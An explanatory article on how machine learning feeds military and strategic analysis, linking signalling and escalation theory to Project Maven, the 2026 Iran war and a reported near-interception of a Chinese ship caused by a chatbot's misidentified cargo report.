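# AI-enabled strategic analysis and crisis communication between rival states

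## Crises, signals and the levels of military decision

AI-enabled strategic analysis is the use of machine learning by armed forces, intelligence services and governments to work out what a rival state is doing, what it may do next and how to respond. The software identifies objects in satellite images, merges reports from different sensors, estimates the chance of future events, drafts plans and prepares briefings for leaders. Most of it consists of decision-support systems, which inform or recommend while a person decides. Crisis communication is what rival governments say and show to one another during a crisis, a confrontation in which leaders believe that war has become more likely and that they have limited time to act. The two are connected because leaders in a crisis must interpret the other side's words and movements, and software now sorts, labels and summarises much of the material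 before they see it.

The concepts used to discuss AI-enabled strategic analysis and crisis communication predate the software, and strategists and political scientists developed most of them with July 1914 and the Cold War in mind.

### One ship, three levels

Military writers sort decisions into levels. The tactical level covers single engagements, the operational level covers campaigns, and the strategic level covers national aims and leaders' decisions. Suppose a destroyer leaves a rival's naval base at night.

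At the tactical level, a sensor operator has a satellite image of an empty berth and, an hour later, a radar track heading south-east at 18 knots. The operator wants to know whether the track is the destroyer that left the berth, which class it belongs to and whether its missiles can reach any important target. These answers can be checked, and another satellite pass will often reveal a mistake.

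The theatre commander, who is responsible for all of a country's forces in a region, looks at the same ship at the operational level. One destroyer means little by itself, but together with two supply ships, a submarine missing from its pen and a rise in air patrols, it could mean that a blockade is starting or that the annual exercise is under way. The commander has to estimate what that force could do in the next few days and which friendly ships would have to move to counter it.

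The head of government may get two lines about the ship in a morning briefing. At the strategic level, the ship matters as evidence of whether the rival's leaders intend to fight, want to look as though they do, or have given the ship no thought at all. A photograph cannot show which of these is true, because that depends on the thinking of another leader, who may not have decided yet.

In a crisis, the levels of military decision overlap. In October 1962, after the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and put a naval quarantine around the island, President Kennedy decided to let the tanker *Bucharest* through. A ship's captain would ordinarily decide whether to stop a tanker, but Kennedy took over the decision because Moscow would read it as a signal.

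### Why rivals have to signal

A signal is a statement or action meant to tell a rival about a state's intentions or resolve. States find signaling hard, which is puzzling because both sides of a dispute would usually gain from knowing where the other stands. The standard explanation comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). It starts from the fact that war harms both sides, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting.

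A simplified version of his model shows why they may still miss it. States A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A therefore expects *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from war and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, and any division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> leaves both better off than war. With even odds and costs of 0.1 each, that range is 0.4 to 0.6. If A knows all this, it demands 0.6 and B gives way.

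Now suppose B's cost of fighting is either 0.1 (resolute) or 0.3 (reluctant), and only B knows which. A can demand 0.6, which B will accept in either case, or 0.8, which a reluctant B will accept but a resolute B will fight over, leaving A with its war payoff of 0.4. The larger demand gives A a higher expected payoff whenever A thinks B is more likely than not to be reluctant. So A can calculate correctly and still end up in a war that neither side wanted.

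A cannot find out whether B is resolute by asking, because B wants to appear resolute either way. If a tough announcement led A to demand less, both a resolute and an irresolute B would make it, and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon's explanation therefore requires both private information about strength and resolve and a reason to misstate it. States may exaggerate their will to fight in order to win concessions, or understate their strength by concealing weapons and war plans whose value depends on secrecy.

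Fearon's main example is July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not stand for military action against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect on Berlin. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how firmly he was backing Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become much harder.

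Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepted that these conditions are necessary for war but argued that they are not sufficient. In his view, what they leave unexplained in any single case is close to random, which gives less reason to hope that better data will predict particular wars.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and indices

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not itself change either side's payoffs. A costly signal is believable because sending it would hurt a bluffing state more than a sincere one, enough to deter the bluff. Fearon listed the usual costly signals: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who broke them. He also warned that such signals can raise the risk of war, because the actions that best prove resolve are often those that a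 less resolved state would consider too dangerous.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, then distinguished two ways a leader can signal resolve. A leader sinks costs by spending something up front that cannot be recovered, such as the money for a mobilisation. A leader ties hands by arranging to suffer later if the threat proves empty, typically through punishment by voters or rivals at home. In his model, leaders never bluff with either signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops does both at once, because the state pays for it regardless and it also improves the odds of winning, which makes fighting more attractive later. When the model includes both effects, leaders can bluff again. The destroyer fits Slantchev's description better than either of Fearon's types. Its fuel is a sunk cost and its new position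 is a military gain, so its departure is some evidence of resolve but well short of proof.

Much of what a government learns about a rival comes from things the rival did not send as messages. The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which an actor can issue easily, from indices, which are too difficult to fake or too much a part of the actor's make-up. Snyder's 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*, treats this distinction as the origin of the later pair "cheap talk" and "costly signals". The pairs do not match perfectly, because a state chooses to send a costly signal but may reveal an index without noticing. A press release calling the destroyer's voyage routine is a signal, while the cancelled shore leave, the ammunition barge alongside and the blood supplies going aboard are indices. Jervis also studied how states manipulate indices once they know that someone is watching,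 so indices are reliable only while they remain hard to fake.

Observers also disagree about which indicators to trust. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and the interests and habits of organisations shape this choice. She predicts that a country's political leaders and its intelligence services will differ over which signs of an adversary's intentions are credible.

### Public, private and third-party messages

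The audience for a message affects what it can convey. A public threat ties hands. When Kennedy announced the Cuban quarantine on television, he made retreat expensive for himself, and Moscow could see that he had. A private message leaves both leaders room to move. Five days later his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would also go, provided that Moscow kept quiet about the bargain. (Washington and Moscow set up their hotline the following year.)

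Trager (2024) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that private words can be informative, even though the logic of cheap talk implies they should carry little information. A threat over one issue can cause a breach in the whole relationship, and a state that cares only mildly about the issue has reason not to run that risk. The listener can therefore learn something from a threat about how much the state cares. This narrows Fearon's result without overturning it, because his proof assumed that an announcement does not affect either side's payoffs, and a possible breach does affect them.

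Third parties complicate signalling further. Some only carry messages, but others are allies or patrons with a stake in the outcome, and a promise that deters an adversary may also embolden the state it protects. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, finds that a patron can signal credibly only if its interests align closely enough with those of its protégé and it is neither too weak nor too powerful. A stronger patron can therefore make war more likely by making credible signals impossible. In his current example, Taiwan, American officials usually affirm some commitment to the island's defence together with support for the "one China" policy, knowing that both Taipei and Beijing will be listening.

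### The threat that leaves something to chance

If a government threatens nuclear war over a border district, its rival will doubt the threat because the war would ruin both of them. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described how such a government can still exert pressure. It can take steps that make war more likely to break out through accident, panic, false alarm or misreading, and leave the rival to decide whether to go on living with that risk. He compared this to two people in a rowing boat. If one says "row, or I'll tip us over", the other will not believe it, but the threat becomes convincing if the first starts rocking the boat, because it may then capsize whether or not anyone wants it to.

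The uncertainty has to come from outside the threatener's control. A leader who says "we may retaliate, or we may not" still has the choice, and the rival can guess what the leader will choose. Schelling therefore pictured the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper as one walks down it, with no clear edge. A weekly risk of disaster that looks tolerable at 1 per cent adds up to about 12 per cent over three months, so the tactic suits only demands that a rival can meet quickly.

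Schelling thought the element of chance in a crisis comes partly from how governments decide. Even an orderly government with cool-headed leaders may reach a different decision depending on who is in the room and which studies the staff have finished. Software that changes what leaders know, and how soon, changes that process and the size of the risk. Schelling also cautioned against treating survival as evidence of safety, since a person who lives through one round of Russian roulette has no good reason to call it safe.

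### Escalation and crisis stability

Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defined escalation in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. They distinguished three ways it can happen.

- **Deliberate escalation** is intentional. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War in the hope of strangling the British economy.
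- **Inadvertent escalation** follows from a deliberate act whose sender did not expect it to be read as escalatory. In 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea after Washington had dismissed the chance of Chinese intervention, and China entered the war. Historians long took the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, as the trigger. Research in Chinese records now points to the crossing of the 38th parallel, much further south.
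- **Accidental escalation** starts with something nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The British bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

The remedies differ and can work against one another. Threats may deter a deliberate act, but they don't stop a state from crossing a threshold it cannot see, so the threshold has to be explained. Accidents call for better equipment, training and orders, but keeping forces on high alert to deter an attack creates more opportunities for accidents. Some cases fit more than one category. A leader who orders a strike because of a false report of attack acts on purpose, yet RAND notes that the event resembles an accident. Errors in automated analysis could lead to the same kind of strike.

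The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, with few examples of fighting that broke out without policymakers' authorisation (CNAS, 2024). This is a fair reason to be less alarmed by every collision at sea. It is less relevant to the Korean case, in which leaders on both sides authorised their forces' actions and one side misjudged what its advance would set off.

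Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, illustrated its absence with an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet in the dark. Each would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Schelling wanted to know whether such fear could reinforce itself even between rational players. In his worked example, each side values mutual restraint at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attack at 0 and falling victim to surprise at −0.5. Each side also has some chance of attacking without good reason, through error or irrationality. If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, both still do best to wait. If it rises past 50 per cent on one side, the other should strike in self-defence, and the first, knowing this, should strike too.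 Fear of attack changes neither side's choice until it reaches the threshold, and then both attack, so it does not build up gradually. A greater advantage from surprise lowers the threshold. If a surprise attack were worth 0.9 to the attacker and −0.9 to the victim, a 10 per cent chance would be enough. Schelling drew the odd but sound conclusion that a state can gain by paying for its enemy's warning system.

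### What the software takes in and puts out

Governments now rely partly on software to estimate whether a rival is about to attack, and the programs do quite different things. A classifier takes a piece of sensor data, such as an image, a radar return or a sound recording, and assigns it a label from a fixed list, usually with a score, as in "destroyer, 0.93". If the ship's type is not on the list, a simple classifier will still choose one of the labels it has. A forecasting model uses data on past events and current conditions, perhaps ship movements, troop counts and news reports, to estimate the probability that a defined event will happen within a defined period, such as a 4 per cent chance of a blockade within thirty days. A language model is an AI system trained on text that can answer questions, summarise reports and propose actions. It takes written material and a request, and many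 current models also accept images. It produces text, such as a summary of the night's reports about the destroyer, a list of explanations for its departure or a draft reply to the rival's ambassador. It has no fixed list of answers, and rewording the request can change the result. The model will supply a probability if an analyst asks for one, but analysts can tell whether the number deserves any weight only by comparing such estimates with how past cases turned out.

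## What machine analysis does at each level of command

In 2017 American intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. The Pentagon started Project Maven so that computer-vision models could scan the footage and alert an analyst when an object of interest appeared. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave Congress this history in *Written Statement for the Record* and described Maven today as one screen shared by everyone from forward operators to the President.

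In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) distinguishes Maven's detection models, which find objects in video and images, from the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that collects the feeds on one display and helps people act on them. News reports often blur the two, so "Maven identified the target" may mean that a model drew a box around a truck, or only that an officer opened a file about the truck in Palantir's software.

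### Finding and nominating targets

At the tactical level, the inputs are drone video, satellite images, radar returns and intercepted transmissions. A detection model gives each object a label, a score, a box on the image and a position. An imagery analyst usually sees this output first. If the analyst accepts it and adds other intelligence, it can become a target nomination, which is a proposal to attack a particular object at a particular place. The nomination goes to a targeting staff and then to an officer with authority to approve the strike.

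According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system also lets a user, after approval, pick an aircraft or other asset while seeing its fuel needs, order the strike and watch the effects through surveillance feeds.

A 2019 strike in Syria shows the limits of detection software. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of their surveillance was pointed at the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. The survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, says the three were driving home from work at an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. Nobody disputes that the object was a vehicle, but a vehicle detector cannot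 determine whether the people inside pose a threat.

Detection models can also fail at the task they were trained for when the setting changes. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings from the air. A model trained on images of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different, and its operators will not always notice the errors.

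### Combining reports and drafting plans

At the operational level, machine analysis works mostly on information that other people have already collected and processed. A satellite photograph, a radar track and an intercepted radio call may all concern the same destroyer. Data-fusion software compares the time, position, speed and type in each report, estimates which reports describe the same object and merges them, so that one ship appears on the map instead of three. The theatre commander's staff receives the result as a common operating picture, a shared map of friendly and enemy forces. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven built this picture in Iran from radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources.

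The Pentagon wants to connect such pictures across all its services and its allies, an effort it calls Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. The aim is a single battle network, which links a military force's sensors, communications, data processing, decision-makers and weapons. Staffs have rehearsed parts of it since 2020 in the Global Information Dominance Experiments, in which distant commands share data and plan together. Such exercises can show that the links work, but they are weaker evidence of how the links would hold up against a rival trying to jam or deceive them.

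In practice, Maven is absorbing much of this network. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports a 2024 contract that extended Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as transport. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon would consider centralising its joint-network efforts as it turns Maven into a permanent programme.

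Planning is the other operational task. A course of action is a candidate plan that sets out which forces go where, in what order and for what purpose, and staffs normally compare several. A language model can take the commander's goal, the positions of forces and the limits on their use, and draft a set of options within minutes. Other software may then test each option against a simulated enemy, and the staff chooses, edits or discards the options. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, examines one such system, COA-GPT, which is still experimental. His main worry is that a plan made quickly from numerical data will leave out morale, surprise and the enemy's reactions.

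In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge, a better-known planning project. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, describes AI agents that would simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action. The Indo-Pacific and European commands were to get the system first, and DefenseScoop (2025) lists campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment as the expected uses. Wider adoption depended on whether the technology met expectations. These reports describe plans and do not establish that any commander has relied on the system.

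Operational planning also needs data about one's own side, and Pentagon officials acknowledge weaknesses here. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper 2026) reports that in September 2026 Stanley said of the tactical uses, "We're really good at that". He added that the department was not good at connecting its supply chains well enough to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days. Some commands are improvising. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent 2026) reports that technologists working beside transport staff during the Iran war prototyped dozens of applications.

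### Warning and briefs for leaders

At the strategic level, the fused military picture is one input among diplomatic reports, intercepted conversations, economic data, speeches and the history of earlier crises. Intelligence agencies use this material for strategic warning, which is notice that a rival may be preparing to attack. They also assess what the rival wants and write briefs for ministers and heads of government. At this level, a model produces a probability or a page of text for a reader who has little time and no access to the original image.

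Probasco and colleagues reviewed a largely American set of products and found companies and officials proposing AI to give early warning of war, forecast political instability and estimate whether a plan would succeed. They advise more suspicion of these uses than of the others. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the missile follows known physical laws, but decisions to go to war follow no such laws, and there are few comparable cases to learn from. Some of the uncertainty would remain even with perfect data, just as knowing the odds of a fair coin doesn't let anyone predict the next toss.

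The more ordinary use of AI at this level is summarising. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot to condense a handbook and a mission report, which it did well. When they repeated a conversation on another day, it gave different suggestions for no apparent reason. Copilot then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which current models have long surpassed, so their test is better evidence that these systems can summarise well than of how often today's models change their answers.

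A language model can influence a leader's brief even if no one has bought a "strategic AI system". In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an American official described telling subordinates not to bring in any product they had not run through AI at least once. Stanley told Congress that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for commercial models, had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026. However, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts adoption below half of the department's employees and considers the quality of the resulting work unproven.

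In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered seven "pace-setting" AI projects. One of them, Project Grant, seems to aim directly at relations with rivals. It is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This could mean applying pressure to a rival, measuring the response and adjusting. If so, software would help to choose signals as well as interpret them, but that is an inference from a single sentence. Stanley added only that the project combines data from military and intelligence sources and that Indo-Pacific Command helps to lead it.

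### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 in what Washington calls Operation Epic Fury. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven software. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days. Pentagon officials have repeatedly confirmed that their forces used Maven throughout, but accounts differ on what it contributed.

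Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform "enabled" the strikes. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, officials say Maven helped plan and coordinate them. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude within Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Their source is a *Washington Post* report. A count of places struck with Maven's help is different from a count of targets that a model proposed, even if both come to 1,000. The public evidence supports the claim that Maven was the common workspace for the air campaign, but not the claim that a model chose 13,000 targets.

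The role of particular language models is even less clear. Breaking Defense reports that Pentagon users went through 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads or writes). That figure shows heavy use, but not whether the tokens were used for tasks such as target files or fuel requests. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that a senior official credited Grok with helping to deliver strikes over 96 hours. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", referring to its dependence on Anthropic. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the Pentagon changed or added models during the campaign.

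The claims about speed need the same care. In one statement, Stanley says that AI cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. The seconds presumably refer to steps that software performs alone, and the hours to the process that people have to complete. AI also appears to save a lot of labour. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, reports that about 20 people now do identification work that took 2,000 analysts during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

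An American strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab on the first day of the war, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to O'Connor, press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model, an old database entry or a hurried reviewer contributed most.

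The campaign also showed how far tactical results can be from strategic ones. In July the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets, yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A long target list is useful for tactical decisions but doesn't help leaders work out what would make Iran's leaders stop.

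### What is in service and what governments have only announced

The announcements can make these programmes look further along than they are. Michael's deputy James Mazol said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Stanley testified in May that the number had grown fourfold to just over 50,000, which does not fit Mazol's figures well, so the two may be counting differently. Most of the other American projects are much less established than Maven.

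| System | Level | Status on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Tactical and operational, with some access for national leaders | Wartime use at all combatant commands |
| European Command's Decision Advantage Environment | Operational | In use; Stanley describes it as a replacement for the older common operating picture |
| GenAI.mil | Staff work at every level | In use |
| Agent Network | Tactical and operational | Launch in June 2026; still in development and fielding |
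| Thunderforge | Operational | Prototype contract from 2025 |
| COA-GPT | Operational | Experiment |
| Project Grant | Apparently strategic | Statement of intent |

Agent Network is the most ambitious of these. It launched in June, according to Edwards (2026) in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Its AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Officials say it does not select or strike targets autonomously. The January order gave all seven projects six months to hold a first demonstration. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status.

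Much less is public about other countries. Israel has used several AI systems in Gaza, and Tech Brew cites a former Israeli chief of staff who said that one could produce around 100 targets a day, whereas about 50 a year were produced before. Like the early Maven, this is a tactical product with strategic consequences. For China, Probasco and colleagues found a request from the People's Liberation Army for software to support battalion and company commanders, and a Chinese company advertising a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System". This is evidence that the army wants such software and that a company offers it, but not that any unit uses it.

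Their Russian example is only a statement that AI will eliminate uncertainty in assessing a situation and remove the human factor from political and military decisions. If Russian planners believed this, they would be making a mistake that better software could not correct.

NATO has bought its own version of Maven for its operational headquarters. Stanley describes a shared digital environment that the United States, NATO and the European Union use to coordinate aid and training for Ukraine. NATO's work on language models is at an earlier stage. Johansson and Riihonen describe one exploratory team and one research group, both looking for suitable military uses.

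### How uncertainty disappears between levels

The destroyer that left port at night shows how a probability can get lost before a report reaches a head of government. Suppose a satellite catches the ship at sea and a classifier labels it "destroyer, 0.93". Fusion software matches it to the radar track with a probability of 0.85. Analysts are 90 per cent sure they have found the two supply ships, and 90 per cent sure the submarine has left its pen. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four judgements are right is 0.93 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 64 per cent.

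The theatre staff must now decide whether this is a blockade or an exercise. Suppose they would put the chance of a blockade at 50 per cent if all four judgements are right and 10 per cent if any is wrong. The chance that all four are right is 0.64, so the overall chance of a blockade is 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.1, or about 36 per cent. But if the display shows every detection above 0.8 as the same solid icon, the four judgements will look like facts, and a planner who treats them as facts will start from 50 per cent. The planner writes that a blockade "may be under way". Someone in the capital shortens the report to two lines, and the head of government reads that the rival has put a blockade force to sea.

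Everyone in this example had good reason to cut detail, since no commander can read a separate score for each of several hundred ships. The harm comes from cutting the one doubt on which the conclusion depends, the weak match between the ship and the radar track. A better summary would say that a blockade is possible, but that this judgement relies on a match the analysts do not fully trust.

A classifier's score of 0.93 means a 93 per cent chance of being right only if someone has checked that its scores match its accuracy on similar images, and a new camera or coastline can make the scores unreliable. A language model that summarises the night's reports may also change "possibly" to "probably", and readers prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, are less likely to ask for the original.

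Armies lost uncertainty in this way long before they had classifiers. In Vietnam, as Gallitelli recounts, American units exaggerated enemy casualties to please their superiors, and the Pentagon treated the totals as a measure of progress. A later survey found that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure. The count was wrong at the tactical level, and even an accurate one would have revealed little about the enemy's determination to keep fighting. Software removes some of the motive to inflate a count, because a detection model has no need to please superiors, but it does not make the count a better measure of that determination.

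### One system at every level

When separate offices use separate systems, a mistake in one may show up as a disagreement with another. Suppose a field unit, a theatre staff and an agency in the capital each check a report against their own sources, and each misses a given error one time in five. If their failures are independent, all three miss it less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If all three check the report against the same database entry, they may all miss the error 20 per cent of the time, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

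The Pentagon has been deliberately moving towards the shared arrangement. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), and Stanley calls the data platform that works alongside it a "single source of truth".

There are good reasons for this. Stanley describes analysts switching between eight disconnected screens, which is slow and makes copying errors more likely. The old checks were also less independent than they looked, since three offices could have been repeating one original report. And a shared system could preserve uncertainty better than a chain of slides, because a senior official could in principle open the brief, trace it back to the image and see the 0.93. That benefit depends on the software keeping the link and the official having time to follow it.

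Using several language models instead of one is only a partial check on errors. The models may catch one another's mistakes in reasoning or wording, but if all of them read the same mistaken track, they will start from the same false fact. An independent check needs a different source of evidence, such as another sensor or an analyst who has not yet seen the machine's answer. Michael argued for more suppliers mainly for another reason, to keep the Pentagon from being stuck with a model that had fallen behind, and by September the Pentagon had moved Maven from Claude to other companies' models.

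### What remains secret

The United States has published more about its military AI than its rivals have, but large gaps remain. Shabibi notes that the number of past strikes assisted by Maven's detection models is still classified. The January strategy lists further projects in classified annexes. Stanley's phrase about a shared screen reaching the President doesn't specify what the President looks at, how often, or whether that includes any estimate of a rival's intentions.

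The most useful missing figure may be how often people reject the software's proposals. If reviewers in the Iran war turned down one nomination in four, they were filtering the machine's output, but if they turned down one in a thousand, either the nominations were extremely good or the reviewers were approving them without checking. To tell which, an outsider would also need the error rate, so the Pentagon would have to investigate what its strikes hit and publish the results.

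## How a mistaken machine finding becomes an official judgement

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to that intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked harder at the report. They found that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation.

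### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and began with intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. It is hard to tell from a manifest whether goods are meant for a nuclear programme, because many of the parts used in one also have ordinary uses. Vacuum pumps, for example, could be for a uranium enrichment plant or a food-packaging factory, and an analyst would need the specification, the buyer and the destination to tell which. Nobody has published what this manifest listed.

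The analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the system combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and produced a conclusion about the cargo. Combining sources this way makes errors harder to spot. If one document correctly describes a pump and another correctly describes a suspicious company, a fluent sentence can link the two even though neither document does.

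The analyst's own check failed first. The analyst could have asked which document supported the words "nuclear weapons", or shown the manifest to a specialist in weapons components. The analyst either took neither step or still missed the mistake after taking one or both.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Readers of such a report assume that a trained person has weighed the sources. Writing one used to take time and some knowledge of the trade, so the format was some evidence that the writer had done this. In Jervis's terms, the format was an index, a sign that is hard to fake, until software made it easy to fake by accident. If a supervisor or second analyst read the report before it went out, they also missed the mistake, but the public accounts do not establish whether anyone did.

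Once the report was circulating, each recipient could assume that somebody earlier had checked it. Commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Their response was understandable, since a shipment of nuclear components into a war zone would be urgent, but they were planning how to board the ship without having established that it carried any.

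Officials caught the mistake just before the operation, when they went back to the underlying intelligence. CNN's account leaves unclear why they did so. If every boarding requires someone to reopen the original sources, the safeguard worked, though late. The same mistake could get through next time if officials checked only because one officer happened to have doubts. Even a reliable check at this stage may come too late, because a ship's crew can see military aircraft approaching and the United States may already have sent Beijing a signal it did not intend.

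### What four unnamed sources can support

CNN's account relies on four unnamed sources. All four described plans to intercept the ship, but only two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

Journalists can lose a qualification in retelling as easily as military staffs can, and some of these distinctions disappeared within a day. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) credits all four sources with the details about the boarding party and the aircraft. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst discovered the error, whereas CNN credited officials.

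CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, which limits the lessons anyone can draw. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear connection, or it may have read too much into a real item with two possible uses. Checking that every claim has a source would catch the first error, but the second can occur even with a good source, so catching it takes someone who knows about pumps.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built for the government. A former senior official quoted in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) described the internal tools as mostly copies of the commercial ones, so the difference may be small. The model's age probably matters more, since newer models invent facts less often, but nobody has said which model this was.

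The government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command gave no immediate comment, and a defence official told Ornedo's outlet, the Daily Beast, that the department does not discuss specific intelligence reports. Four sources agree on the outline, which is reasonable evidence that something like this happened. The claim that it nearly caused a war is one person's opinion, and a boarding could also have ended in a furious protest and an apology.

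### Trusting a machine too much or too little

The analyst's mistake looks like automation bias, which psychologists studied long before chatbots. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it caught the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though their gauges contradicted it. The second result is closer to the cargo case, where evidence against the chatbot's answer was presumably also available.

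People can also make the opposite mistake of trusting an algorithm too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. This distrust leads to worse forecasts if the algorithm is better. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

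An intelligence service may therefore have both problems at once, with a junior analyst accepting whatever the chatbot produces and a veteran ignoring a good warning because it came from software. A publicised near miss such as the cargo-ship report could lead more people to ignore good warnings from software.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) investigated who makes which mistake through an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries whose AI industries ranged from small to large. The participants had to identify aircraft in a security setting. Some received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and the researchers described the adviser as highly competent or less so. They then measured whether people changed their first answer to match the advice.

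People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The authors compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overrate their ability. People's choices also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

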